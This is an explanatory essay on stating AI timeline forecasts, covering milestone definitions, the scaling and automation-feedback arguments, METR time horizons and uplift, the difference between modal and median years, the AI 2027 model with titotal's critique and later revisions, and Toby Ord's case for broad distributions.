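# How to state AI timelines: confidence in the mechanism and uncertainty about the date

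## What a timeline claim contains

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability or have some effect on the world. People have made such forecasts since the field began. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) starts with Alan Turing's estimate that machines would pass his conversation test 30% of the time by 2000. Later forecasters' dates varied widely and never converged, and experts' dates looked no different from anyone else's. A typical claim today is "AGI by 2030", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means, roughly, AI that can do almost any mental task that people can.

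A claim such as "AGI by 2030" combines the belief that some causal process, the mechanism, leads to AGI with the belief that it will get there by about 2030. The mechanism might be more computing power yielding more capable AI, or AI speeding up its own development. A forecaster can be right about the mechanism and wrong by a decade about its speed, and a reader who sees only the year cannot tell which belief the forecaster is more confident in.

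A full timeline claim includes a defined milestone, a mechanism, the inputs that drive it, a spread of dates with probabilities, and the forecaster's assumptions about the world in the meantime. Public claims often leave some of these out. Armstrong and colleagues count a statement about the future as a prediction only if it constrains what one expects to see. Conditional statements can pass that test, but a claim can hardly pass it if the milestone is undefined. One of their examples, a forecast of an AI "Omega point" in 2040, means little until the reader works out what would count as one.

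### The milestone

The wording of a question alone can move the predicted date by decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, but 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. Machines that met the first description could presumably meet the second.

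The group has largely replaced "AGI" with narrower milestones, and its 2025 model includes a test for each. In the table, "research taste" means skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them.

| Milestone | Meaning | Test in the 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Working alone in the present day, on 5% of the company's compute, it is as productive as the human coders would be without AI |
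| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would prefer it, on its own, to a team of the best human researchers without AI | It qualifies as an AC and, on 1% of the company's compute, has the research taste of a staff made up entirely of researchers as good as the company's best |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | It is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it can fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |

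These tests are thought experiments, since nobody will put a finished AC in a 2025 office. But they settle questions that the word "AGI" leaves open, such as whether a system counts if it needs all of a company's computers to replace one engineer.

Transformative AI is an older term, defined by its effect on the world. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report defined it as AI with at least as big an impact as the Industrial Revolution. It could therefore arrive well after TED-AI if firms are slow to adopt TED-AI, or earlier if less general systems are enough to have that impact.

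### The mechanism and its inputs

A trend on a chart does not explain its own cause. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish causal from non-causal models, and give Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, as a very successful non-causal model. Such a trend can hold for decades, but an observer can't tell from the trend alone what would change it. A causal model names inputs that an observer can track. Current forecasts rely heavily on two causal arguments.

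The scaling argument is that capability rises predictably with effective compute, so enough of it yields transformative AI. Effective compute is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, describes it as the physical computation a given level of performance would require if algorithms did not improve. A training run ten times larger, on algorithms three times as efficient, counts as thirty times the effective compute. To get a date, the forecaster estimates how much effective compute transformative AI requires, projects the growth of both factors, and finds where the projection reaches the requirement. The projection depends on growth in money, chips, energy and researchers, and the AI Futures Project sees a significant chance that this growth will slow in the near future. The requirement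 is even less certain, because nobody has yet built transformative AI. Effective compute is also difficult to measure, because comparing algorithms "at equal performance" requires some measure of performance.

The automation-feedback argument is that AI which does AI research speeds up its own improvement. AI first takes over coding, so a company can run experiments faster, and later takes over choosing the experiments. The resulting better models then do the next round of research. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of how far AI was accelerating research at the AI company Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, described the naive extrapolation that if this acceleration compounds, superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) follows within a year.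 The main uncertainty is whether the acceleration compounds, because new ideas get harder to find and experiments need computing power that faster coding does not supply.

The arguments overlap, since faster research raises the algorithmic part of effective compute. But a forecaster who accepts the first argument and doubts that the second adds much will usually give later dates.

Two measures are often used to track this progress, and readers often misread both. The first is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, runs the AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating task length to the AI's chance of success. The 50% horizon is the task length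 at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. When the paper appeared, this horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) noted that it grew about sixfold over the next nine months, which works out to a doubling every three and a half months.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI can work unattended. AI agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be very different. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, comparable to a freelancer, rather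 than from staff who know the code. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its current tasks give unreliable readings above 16 hours, so the measure is least reliable for the most capable models.

The other measure is uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the people who use it. An uplift figure is meaningful only if it specifies which people and which work. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had to reconcile three estimates: 1.04 to 1.2 times from a METR study, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part; 1.7 times for AI research labour as a whole, from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt; and 4 times from a survey of Anthropic's own staff. They preferred uplift to the time horizon as a basis for dating AC, partly because it is much clearer what level of uplift would correspond to AC. An uplift figure also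 depends on what the AI is compared with. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using the model Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times over working with another AI rather than without one. A company whose engineers work twice as fast does not make progress twice as fast, because experiments still have to wait for computing power.

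Forecasters can agree on every measurement and still give different dates. Epoch AI points out that someone may give a late date without expecting slower progress on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to how close human-level AI is. Epoch's example is Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, and the company Mechanize. They disagree about how benchmark results relate to human-level AI, which a date alone doesn't show.

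### The spread of dates and the conditions

A timeline claim such as "by 2030" needs a probability. Anthropic predicted very powerful AI by early 2027 without giving a clear one. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* therefore discusses what the company meant, since only some of Anthropic's statements sounded like more than 50%.

A forecaster who gives a whole distribution avoids this. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving. The mode is the single most likely year. An 80% interval usually runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, leaving a 10% chance that the milestone arrives earlier and a 10% chance that it arrives later or never. In August 2026, Lifland's interval for AC ran from June 2027 to October 2070, with a median of January 2030. It extended two and a half years before the median and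 about forty years after it.

Such a distribution is right-skewed, with a long tail of late dates. Arrival cannot come earlier than today, but many things could delay it. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project attributes the tail partly to an expected slowdown in the growth of compute and the research workforce, which spreads the remaining probability over more years.

In a distribution of this shape, the mode normally falls before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2027, 20% to 2028, 15% to 2029 and 10% to 2030, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later decades. The mode is 2028. The running total is 45% at the end of 2029 and 55% at the end of 2030, so the median falls in 2030. The tail doesn't change the mode because no single late year gets much probability, but the late years together hold nearly half of it, which makes the median later. The mean is usually later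 still. OpenStax's *2.6 Skewness and the Mean, Median, and Mode* gives a small right-skewed data set with mode 7, median 7.5 and mean 7.7. This order is common but not guaranteed, since skewness alone does not determine it, as East Carolina University's *Skewness and the Relative Positions of Mean, Median, and Mode* warns.

The difference between a modal year and a median has caused confusion. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. That was the group's modal year, and their medians were somewhat later. Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 during the writing. Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as something like an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Several newspapers later reported that the group had pushed back its forecast, but they were comparing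 the old mode with a new median. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* sets out to correct this error. The group's medians had moved later by then, but by less than that comparison suggested.

Conditions can also change a claim without readers noticing. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its supplementary materials had implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention, while some of its forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. It now gives its dates on the condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the November revision in which all the authors came to expect SAR in 2027, likewise assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments imposed a long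 pause next spring and no SAR appeared, that would not make the forecast wrong, because its condition would not have been met.

### Separating the mechanism from the date

A little probability theory keeps the two beliefs apart. Let q be mechanism confidence, the probability that the process, left to run, leads to the milestone. Let F(t) be the chance of arrival by date t if the mechanism works, and G(t) the chance of arrival by then if it does not, since some other route might get there. Then

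P(arrival by t) = q F(t) + (1 − q) G(t)

Date uncertainty is the spread of F. The headline probability combines all three quantities, so forecasters with very different beliefs can give the same one. For example, hypothetical forecaster A might be nearly sure of the mechanism but unsure of the date, while forecaster B doubts the mechanism but thinks it will work soon if it works at all.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
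|---|---|---|
| Mechanism confidence, q | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| F(2030) | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| G(2030) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Chance of arrival by 2030 | 0.362 | 0.360 |
| q if nothing has arrived by the end of 2030 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| q if the milestone has arrived by then | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Both would say "about 36% by 2030", so they would appear to agree. Suppose 2030 ends and nothing has arrived. For A, either the mechanism works but takes longer (0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54), or it does not work and no other route succeeded by then (0.10 × 0.98 = 0.098). Bayes' rule reweights each hypothesis by the probability it gave to what happened, so A's confidence in the mechanism becomes 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.098), or about 0.85. For B, the same two products are 0.15 and 0.49, and confidence drops to about 0.23.

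In general, a miss multiplies the odds that the mechanism works by (1 − F(t)) / (1 − G(t)), which is about 0.61 for A and 0.31 for B. A missed date therefore counts against the mechanism only to the extent that the forecaster thought the milestone more likely by then if the mechanism works than if it doesn't. Critics who treat every missed year as a refutation are assuming that F was close to 1 by that year, and they should check whether the forecaster ever said so. B would also have learned more if the milestone had arrived, because B's confidence would have risen from 0.50 to 0.97, while A's was already high and would have risen only a little.

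A would lose confidence too, but more slowly. If A had also stated F(2040) = 0.90 and G(2040) = 0.05, and the predicted event had not happened by 2040, q would fall to about 0.49.

People can abuse the same arithmetic by asserting a mechanism without dates. F then never rises above G by any year that can be checked, so the multiplier never falls below 1 and no amount of waiting counts against the claim. By the standard of Armstrong and colleagues, a claim like "It will happen eventually" is barely a prediction, because it doesn't change expectations for any particular year.

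Redrawing F after every missed date has much the same effect and is harder to spot. A's earlier numbers limit A's next forecast. Suppose A had put F(2035) at 0.70 before the miss. Then 0.30 of the original probability lies between 2030 and 2035, out of the 0.60 that remains, so the chance of arrival by 2035 if the mechanism works is now 50%. If A announces 30% instead, that is a new forecast, and A should give readers evidence for it beyond the fact that 2030 has passed.

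## Giving a date from an explicit model and revising it

Some forecasters build a quantitative model, publish it with its assumptions, use it to estimate a date, and change the date when new evidence arrives or someone finds a mistake. The AI Futures Project has worked this way in public since April 2025. Its dates have moved later and then earlier, so readers can now judge the practice by its record of revisions.

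The best argument for giving a date from an explicit model is that outsiders can check and correct the result. In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues complained that claims about the future are often vague, and argued that concrete predictions let people work out years later who was right. They compared their scenario to the US military's war games over Taiwan, which are useful even though no real war would follow the script. When the AI Futures Project published a new model in December 2025, the group argued that a model also shows readers how the forecaster weighed many considerations that would otherwise stay hidden. The group says that data support only some of the model's parameters and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Visitors to the model's website can replace any parameter they disagree with.

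Critics can find bugs in a published model, but they can do little with "around 2030, I think" except disagree. Within three months of AI 2027's publication, two people had found problems that moved its dates by years.

### The AI 2027 model and titotal's critique

In the AI 2027 scenario, a superhuman coder (SC) arrives in March 2027, and superintelligence follows within about a year. An SC is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineers at the leading company can do, much faster and more cheaply. It was the group's earlier coding milestone and is slightly more demanding than AC.

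The simpler of the group's two models for dating the SC extrapolated METR's time horizon to the length an SC would need, with AI speeding up the research along the way. A separate forecast covered the time from SC to superintelligence. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained why he expects that time to be short if the SC arrives soon and long if it arrives late. If full coding automation comes within a year, it will have taken little extra compute and algorithmic progress, which suggests that the next steps will not take much either.

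Most of the later argument was about the shape of the time-horizon curve. The model gave 45% weight to exponential growth, in which every doubling of the horizon takes the same amount of progress, 45% to superexponential growth, in which doublings get easier, and 10% to something slower. In the superexponential case, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, leaving aside any speed-up from AI doing research. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The times for infinitely many doublings add up to 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point.

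In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique pointing out that the starting horizon does not appear in that sum. If today's AI could only manage tasks of a nanosecond, the curve would still reach infinity in 45 months. The length of task that an SC needs hardly matters either. Lifland had put it at ten years and his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic at a month and a half, but this eighty-fold disagreement makes little difference to the date because the curve is so steep by then. The 10% figure mattered a great deal, and the forecasters had given it no uncertainty. titotal then fitted two superexponential curves to METR's eleven data points. Both fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

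The authors replied at length in late 2025. They answered the nanosecond case by saying that anyone who starts from a much shorter horizon should also assume slower doublings at the start, because the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. They agreed that many curves fit the data, but defended theirs on conceptual grounds. They argued that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. Lifland also argues that long tasks draw on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from a 100-year task to a 500-year task should require fewer new skills than going from a one-minute task to a five-minute task.

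Both arguments support the view that growth eventually speeds up, but they provide little evidence about when, and the forecast date depends on that timing. Lifland concedes this. He told AXRP that the method's two big limitations are the difficulty of setting the curve's shape and the disagreement over how capable an AI must be to count as an automated coder. He has nevertheless doubled his own weight on superexponential growth, to about 90%.

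titotal's most consequential finding came from running the model backwards. The code implied that AI research was going about 66% faster than in 2022 because of AI assistance, while Jurkovic's own estimate was 3 to 30%. The authors traced this to a bug. The code interpolated between today's research speed-up (1.1 times) and the SC's (8.5 times) by taking geometric means, so the halfway value was about 3.06. They had meant to subtract one first, interpolate between 0.1 and 7.5, and add the one back, which gives 1.87. Fixing this alone moved the median SC date back by nine months.

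The group had offered to pay for corrections, and gave $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. After all the corrections, the median with Lifland's parameters moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of an SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group also admitted that a widely shared graph of the future time horizon was an illustration and had not come from the model.

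They did not accept titotal's broader conclusion that nobody should base life decisions on a model without strong conceptual or empirical support, and answered that the alternative to modelling is intuition alone. They agreed that people should look for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty, but thought that making even a robust plan requires some idea of how likely the possible futures are. Both sides have a point. Nobody should decide their career solely on a median that moved 27 months when two readers checked the code, but an intuition with the same error would probably have gone uncorrected.

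### The December 2025 rebuild

The replacement model still extrapolated METR's time horizon to estimate the date of the first milestone, which was now AC. It then simulated how AI acquires research taste and how fast AI improves once it needs no human researchers. Each run drew a value for every uncertain parameter, and thousands of runs gave a spread of dates.

With Lifland's parameters at their median values and superexponential growth, the old model had put the SC in January 2027. The new one put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke the five years down as follows:

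| Change to the model | Effect on the SC date |
|---|---|
| Less acceleration from AI before the SC arrives | about 2 years later |
| Slower projected growth in compute and research staff | about 1 year later |
| Computing power for experiments added as an input | about 1 year later |
| Updated parameters, mostly for the time horizon | about 1 year later |

Part of the first item was the bug that titotal had exposed, and another part was the group's unrecognised assumption that software improvements do not get harder to find. Only about 0.6 of the five years came directly from comparing a prediction with a measurement, because METR's 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than the median parameters implied. The group acknowledged that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

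The rebuild changed the group's view of the mechanism as well as the date. In the AI 2027 model, once AI did all the research, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 30% less time than the last, even with no additional computing power. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only improving research taste drives it. Doublings got faster in only 38% of simulations. The group still thought a fast takeoff quite possible, partly because compute would keep growing, but they were much less sure that the software feedback loop could sustain itself.

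Both Kokotajlo and Lifland adjusted the model's output. Lifland moved his AC median from late 2030 to mid 2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of training data. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the spread on both sides, giving a 9% chance to things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance to there still being no AGI in 2050. He also reported the model's result with a plain exponential in place of the superexponential that titotal had objected to. That moved AC five years later, to 2034, or to 2030 if the horizon kept doubling about every four months, as it had recently.

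### The year in the title

The year in the name AI 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the team began drafting. When his median moved later, the team kept the year because changing it would have meant a lot of rewriting. Astral Codex Ten subtitled its launch post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Lifland later told AXRP that the name had made people focus on the exact year more than the team expected, and had annoyed some who found that 2027 was not the authors' median.

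Newspapers that reported a delay after the December model came out compared the old mode with the new medians. In a clarification published in January 2026, the AI Futures Project pointed out that some articles had also implied that the authors were confident of 2027. Some articles mistook the dates on the model's website for Kokotajlo's, when the default display used Lifland's parameters. The medians for AGI did move later, Kokotajlo's from 2028 to December 2030 and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. Their most likely years moved less and were still around 2028 or 2029.

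The group accepted some of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently. It changed the website's default parameters to Kokotajlo's and wrote to the publications. The AI Futures Project reported that only one replied, and that it denied anything was wrong.

The clarification also restated two beliefs the authors had held throughout: that AGI and superintelligence will eventually be built and might be built soon, and that nobody can confidently name the year. A title consisting of a year could not express both their confidence in the mechanism and their uncertainty about the date.

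Readers can make a similar mistake by subtracting one median from another. Early in 2026 Lifland's medians for AC and TED-AI were three years apart, at 2032 and 2035, but his median for the gap itself was about 1.25 years. The figures differ because the wait for AC and the gap after it both have long right tails, and the median of the sum of two such quantities is larger than the sum of their medians.

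### The 2026 revisions

In 2026 the dates moved earlier. The table gives each author's median for full coding automation, meaning SC in the first row and AC in the others.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributed the April change mostly to measurements. METR had revised its set of tasks, and newly tested models had stayed on the faster trend. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Sales also supported the change. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after release.

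Kokotajlo also made a different kind of change. He lowered the time horizon he thought AC would need from three years to one because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a plain exponential, that removes about 1.6 doublings and makes the forecast about six months earlier. The model makes this change visible, which is a strength, but the change still rests on an impression of one product.

By August, Lifland and colleagues wanted a better measure than the time horizon, because disagreements about its curve lead to very different dates. They added two alternatives, AI company revenue and coding uplift, and preferred coding uplift.

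### Extrapolating uplift

The simple version of the uplift model assumes that (uplift − 1) grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the excess over 1 is AI's actual contribution. This is the same subtraction that the 2025 code had left out. If U is coding uplift today, A is the uplift at which AC arrives, and d is the doubling time of the excess, then

months until AC = d × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1))

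Kokotajlo's median estimates were U = 2, A = 20 and d = 5 months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026 gives May 2028 for AC. The other rows change one input at a time.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Months to AC | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
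| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 | spring 2030 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The starting value of 1.04 is the low end of METR's estimate, and 4 is the average from Anthropic's staff survey. The final row uses the full model's median-case uplift at AC. Kokotajlo thought this value was slightly too high, since AI can also do coding tasks less efficiently than people do.

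Every row has the same mechanism, in which AI speeds up programmers by a growing factor until the company no longer needs them, but the dates range over more than two and a half years. If AC hasn't arrived by January 2028, that is evidence against a 3.5-month doubling time but very weak evidence about whether growing uplift leads to AC. A stall in uplift would be stronger evidence. With Kokotajlo's figures, uplift should reach about 3 in January 2027 and 5 in June, so a reader could notice a stall long before the forecast date.

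The target matters much less than it did with the time horizon, because raising it from 20 to 32 delays the date by only three or four months. Varying the doubling time within its plausible range changes the date most, since the wait is proportional to it, and the evidence for it is thin. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 grew twelvefold, which implies a doubling about every two months. The authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey followed Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was ahead of the company's long-term trend. They thought staff probably overstate how much AI helps them, but a constant exaggeration would not create a trend. Kokotajlo settled on five months partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that growth was slower.

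In the full model, the excess grows faster as AC approaches, because AI takes over a rising share of coding tasks and speeds up the research behind its own progress. Each author also weighted the three yardsticks and adjusted the result, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, with an 80% interval from January 2027 to April 2030. Brendan Halstead, forecasting for the first time in the series, gave a median of January 2029, with an interval from January 2027 to January 2050.

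All three yardsticks gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than three separate studies would provide, because the same people chose the parameters each time. They acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

### Good updating or spreads that were too narrow

The April update was subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Moving both ways is a good sign, because a coherent forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after the next piece of evidence. They may expect to change their mind, but if they expect to move in a particular direction on average, they should already have moved.

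The AI Futures Project lists Lifland's medians for AGI from 2021 to April 2025 as 2060, 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. Five successive moves to earlier dates suggest that he was reacting too slowly. Lifland says he discounted short timelines in the early years because people who go into AI safety tend to hold them already. Later in 2025, the date moved in the other direction, to 2033 and 2035. The April and August 2026 revisions both moved the group's dates earlier again.

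Kokotajlo broke the rule openly in December 2025. In the AI Futures Project post, he mentioned private information that pointed to shorter timelines and said he would revisit his forecast in a few months and expected to move it earlier. His published median was therefore already too late by his own judgment. He may have had good reasons to wait until he could say more, but in the meantime readers had a forecast that he expected to change.

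The spread in the 2025 model's raw output was much too narrow by the group's own later standards. The new model gave only a 9% chance that an SC would arrive before the old model's median date. The old simulations varied many parameters but could not allow for bugs or missing inputs, which turned out to matter more than any of the parameters they varied.

The authors' adjusted forecasts did better. In April 2025 the model's two versions gave 2027 and 2028 for SC, but Lifland distrusted the model enough to put his own median at 2030. Sixteen months later, after the model had been rebuilt and several new AI systems had come out, his median for the slightly easier AC was January 2030. Kokotajlo's median also ended up close to where it began.

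Their later revisions look ordinary given the uncertainty they had stated. While the December forecasts were still current, Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo gave about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. AC should come no later than AGI, so Kokotajlo's probability for AC by then was at least 20%. By August it was a little over 50%, at most about a fourfold increase in the odds, which eight months of surprisingly fast progress in coding could justify. Over the same period, Lifland's 80% interval for AC narrowed from about 57 years to 43, mostly because its late end moved from 2085 to 2070. That fits what the AI Futures Project had told a reader, that new data should on average reduce the uncertainty, "or else we're messing something up".

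Small revisions deserve less attention than they get. A forecaster who commented on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* first placed their own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After looking at their numbers again, they found that they were close to Lifland on both AC and TED-AI, and said their views were not very stable on reflection. If reconsidering can move a median that far, a shift of a few months between quarterly updates may not reflect any news about AI.

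The gap between the two authors' forecasts raises more doubt about their spreads than the changes in either author's forecast over time do. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that AC would arrive after April 2030. Lifland, using the same evidence and the same model, gave almost 50%. A reader with no reason to prefer either forecast should put the chance at nearly 30%, about three times Kokotajlo's figure.

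## Giving a broad distribution instead of a year

When forecasters disagree as widely as Kokotajlo and Lifland do, the philosopher Toby Ord thinks people should hold a broad distribution rather than choose between them. In Forethought's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, he argues that nobody has enough evidence to hold either short or long timelines, and that everyone's distribution should run from the next few years to many decades away.

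Ord's milestone is transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose it because most plans need to produce results before that point.

Ord argues mainly from the disagreement between well-informed people. A forecaster who gives a narrow range has to assume that equally well-placed colleagues who disagree are very unlikely to see things more clearly, although among equals that happens half the time. Many of these colleagues also give wide distributions. He points to a set of leading estimates from 2023 in which every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

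He also uses Kokotajlo as an example, because Kokotajlo is known for short timelines. The distribution in the essay is for TED-AI and predates the November 2026 revision that moved Kokotajlo's dates earlier. Its mode was 2028, but it gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median was 2030, and its 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. It put 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on everything later.

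Ord doubts that any single number can summarise such a curve. He thinks that if Kokotajlo had said "four years", almost everyone would have heard "three to five". A policymaker who finally understood the curve might reply that Kokotajlo has no idea when TED-AI will arrive. Ord admits that this reply undersells the forecast, but considers it a much better summary than "four years".

Naming a year can also damage a forecaster's reputation. Academics may mean it as a median, but Ord observes that most people hear a deadline and can complain when it passes that nothing has happened. He expected AI 2027 to face this complaint, even though Kokotajlo and colleagues had added a note to its website in November 2025 saying they did not know exactly when AGI would be built.

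A reader of the essay asked how to explain this to friends who don't think in distributions. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. That conveys some of the spread in one sentence, though listeners may treat 2040 as a deadline. Another reader suggested giving the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, much as American universities report admitted students' test scores.

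### How far apart forecasters are

Ord's median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to 100 years. He gave the same median in an interview (Wiblin, 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*) and said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), who answered between 20 April and 11 May. The institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks,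 for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. The median expert's year, assuming it does happen, was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

People who quote these years often drop the condition. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance does not reach 50% until the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because it combines medians from separate questions.)

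Other forecasters expect powerful AI much sooner. Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that the forecasting group Sentinel has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Central year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047 |
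| Toby Ord | March 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | about 2028 |

Some of the 22-year gap between Sentinel and the expert panel exists because they answered different questions. A system could be superhuman at most things and still fail the panel's test because it costs too much, does badly in one unusual occupation, or hasn't yet convinced half the panel. Timing may also explain some of the gap, since the panel answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic. But these differences are unlikely to explain two decades, especially since superhuman AI sounds harder to build than AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional.

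Real disagreement is easier to see when people answer the same question. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave the same event more than a 50% chance.

In the 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date moved by decades depending on the wording, and the shorter-term forecasts were similarly inconsistent. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the academics gave a 25% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance that AI could do the single job of AI researcher by 2033.

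"Timelines" can mean several things. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six meanings, ranging from the time until someone develops a system with particular abilities to the time until everyone on Earth dies. Ord's essay gave three examples of his threshold, which were AI that could take over, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the rate of technological progress. Readers objected that these might come years apart. Ord agreed, but said that a precise definition can measure the wrong thing. A forecast of when AI could do 99% of remote jobs may depend on whether the law reserves the last few for humans, which has little to do with the deadline for solving alignment.

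This matters for Ord's argument because a mixture of forecasts about different milestones is wider than anyone's real uncertainty about one of them. He suggests that a reader could do a lot worse than to average the 2023 distributions of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil. Averaging those is fair because all three were answering the question about 99% of remote jobs, but averaging the forecasts in the table would not be.

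Allowing for disagreement among experts also widens a forecast less than one might expect. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement with each other each made up about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, across all its questions. If variation means variance, an expert who gave every colleague's view the same weight as their own would double the variance of their forecast, making it about 1.4 times as wide. Most of the width of a very broad distribution therefore has to come from the forecaster's own uncertainty.

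### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster is calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. For dates, about 80% of outcomes should fall inside the forecaster's 80% intervals, and about half should come before their median dates. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the median forecasts from an older survey of AI experts with what had happened since. The experts were too early on six milestones and too late on six, so they showed no consistent bias.

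A forecast is sharper when its distribution is narrower. Someone who gave every new technology an interval of three to 100 years might be well calibrated, but their forecasts would be little help to anyone deciding what to do next year. Forecasters therefore usually aim for the sharpest distribution that is still calibrated. Ord makes a good case against being too sharp, but his case doesn't show that three to 100 years is as narrow as the evidence allows.

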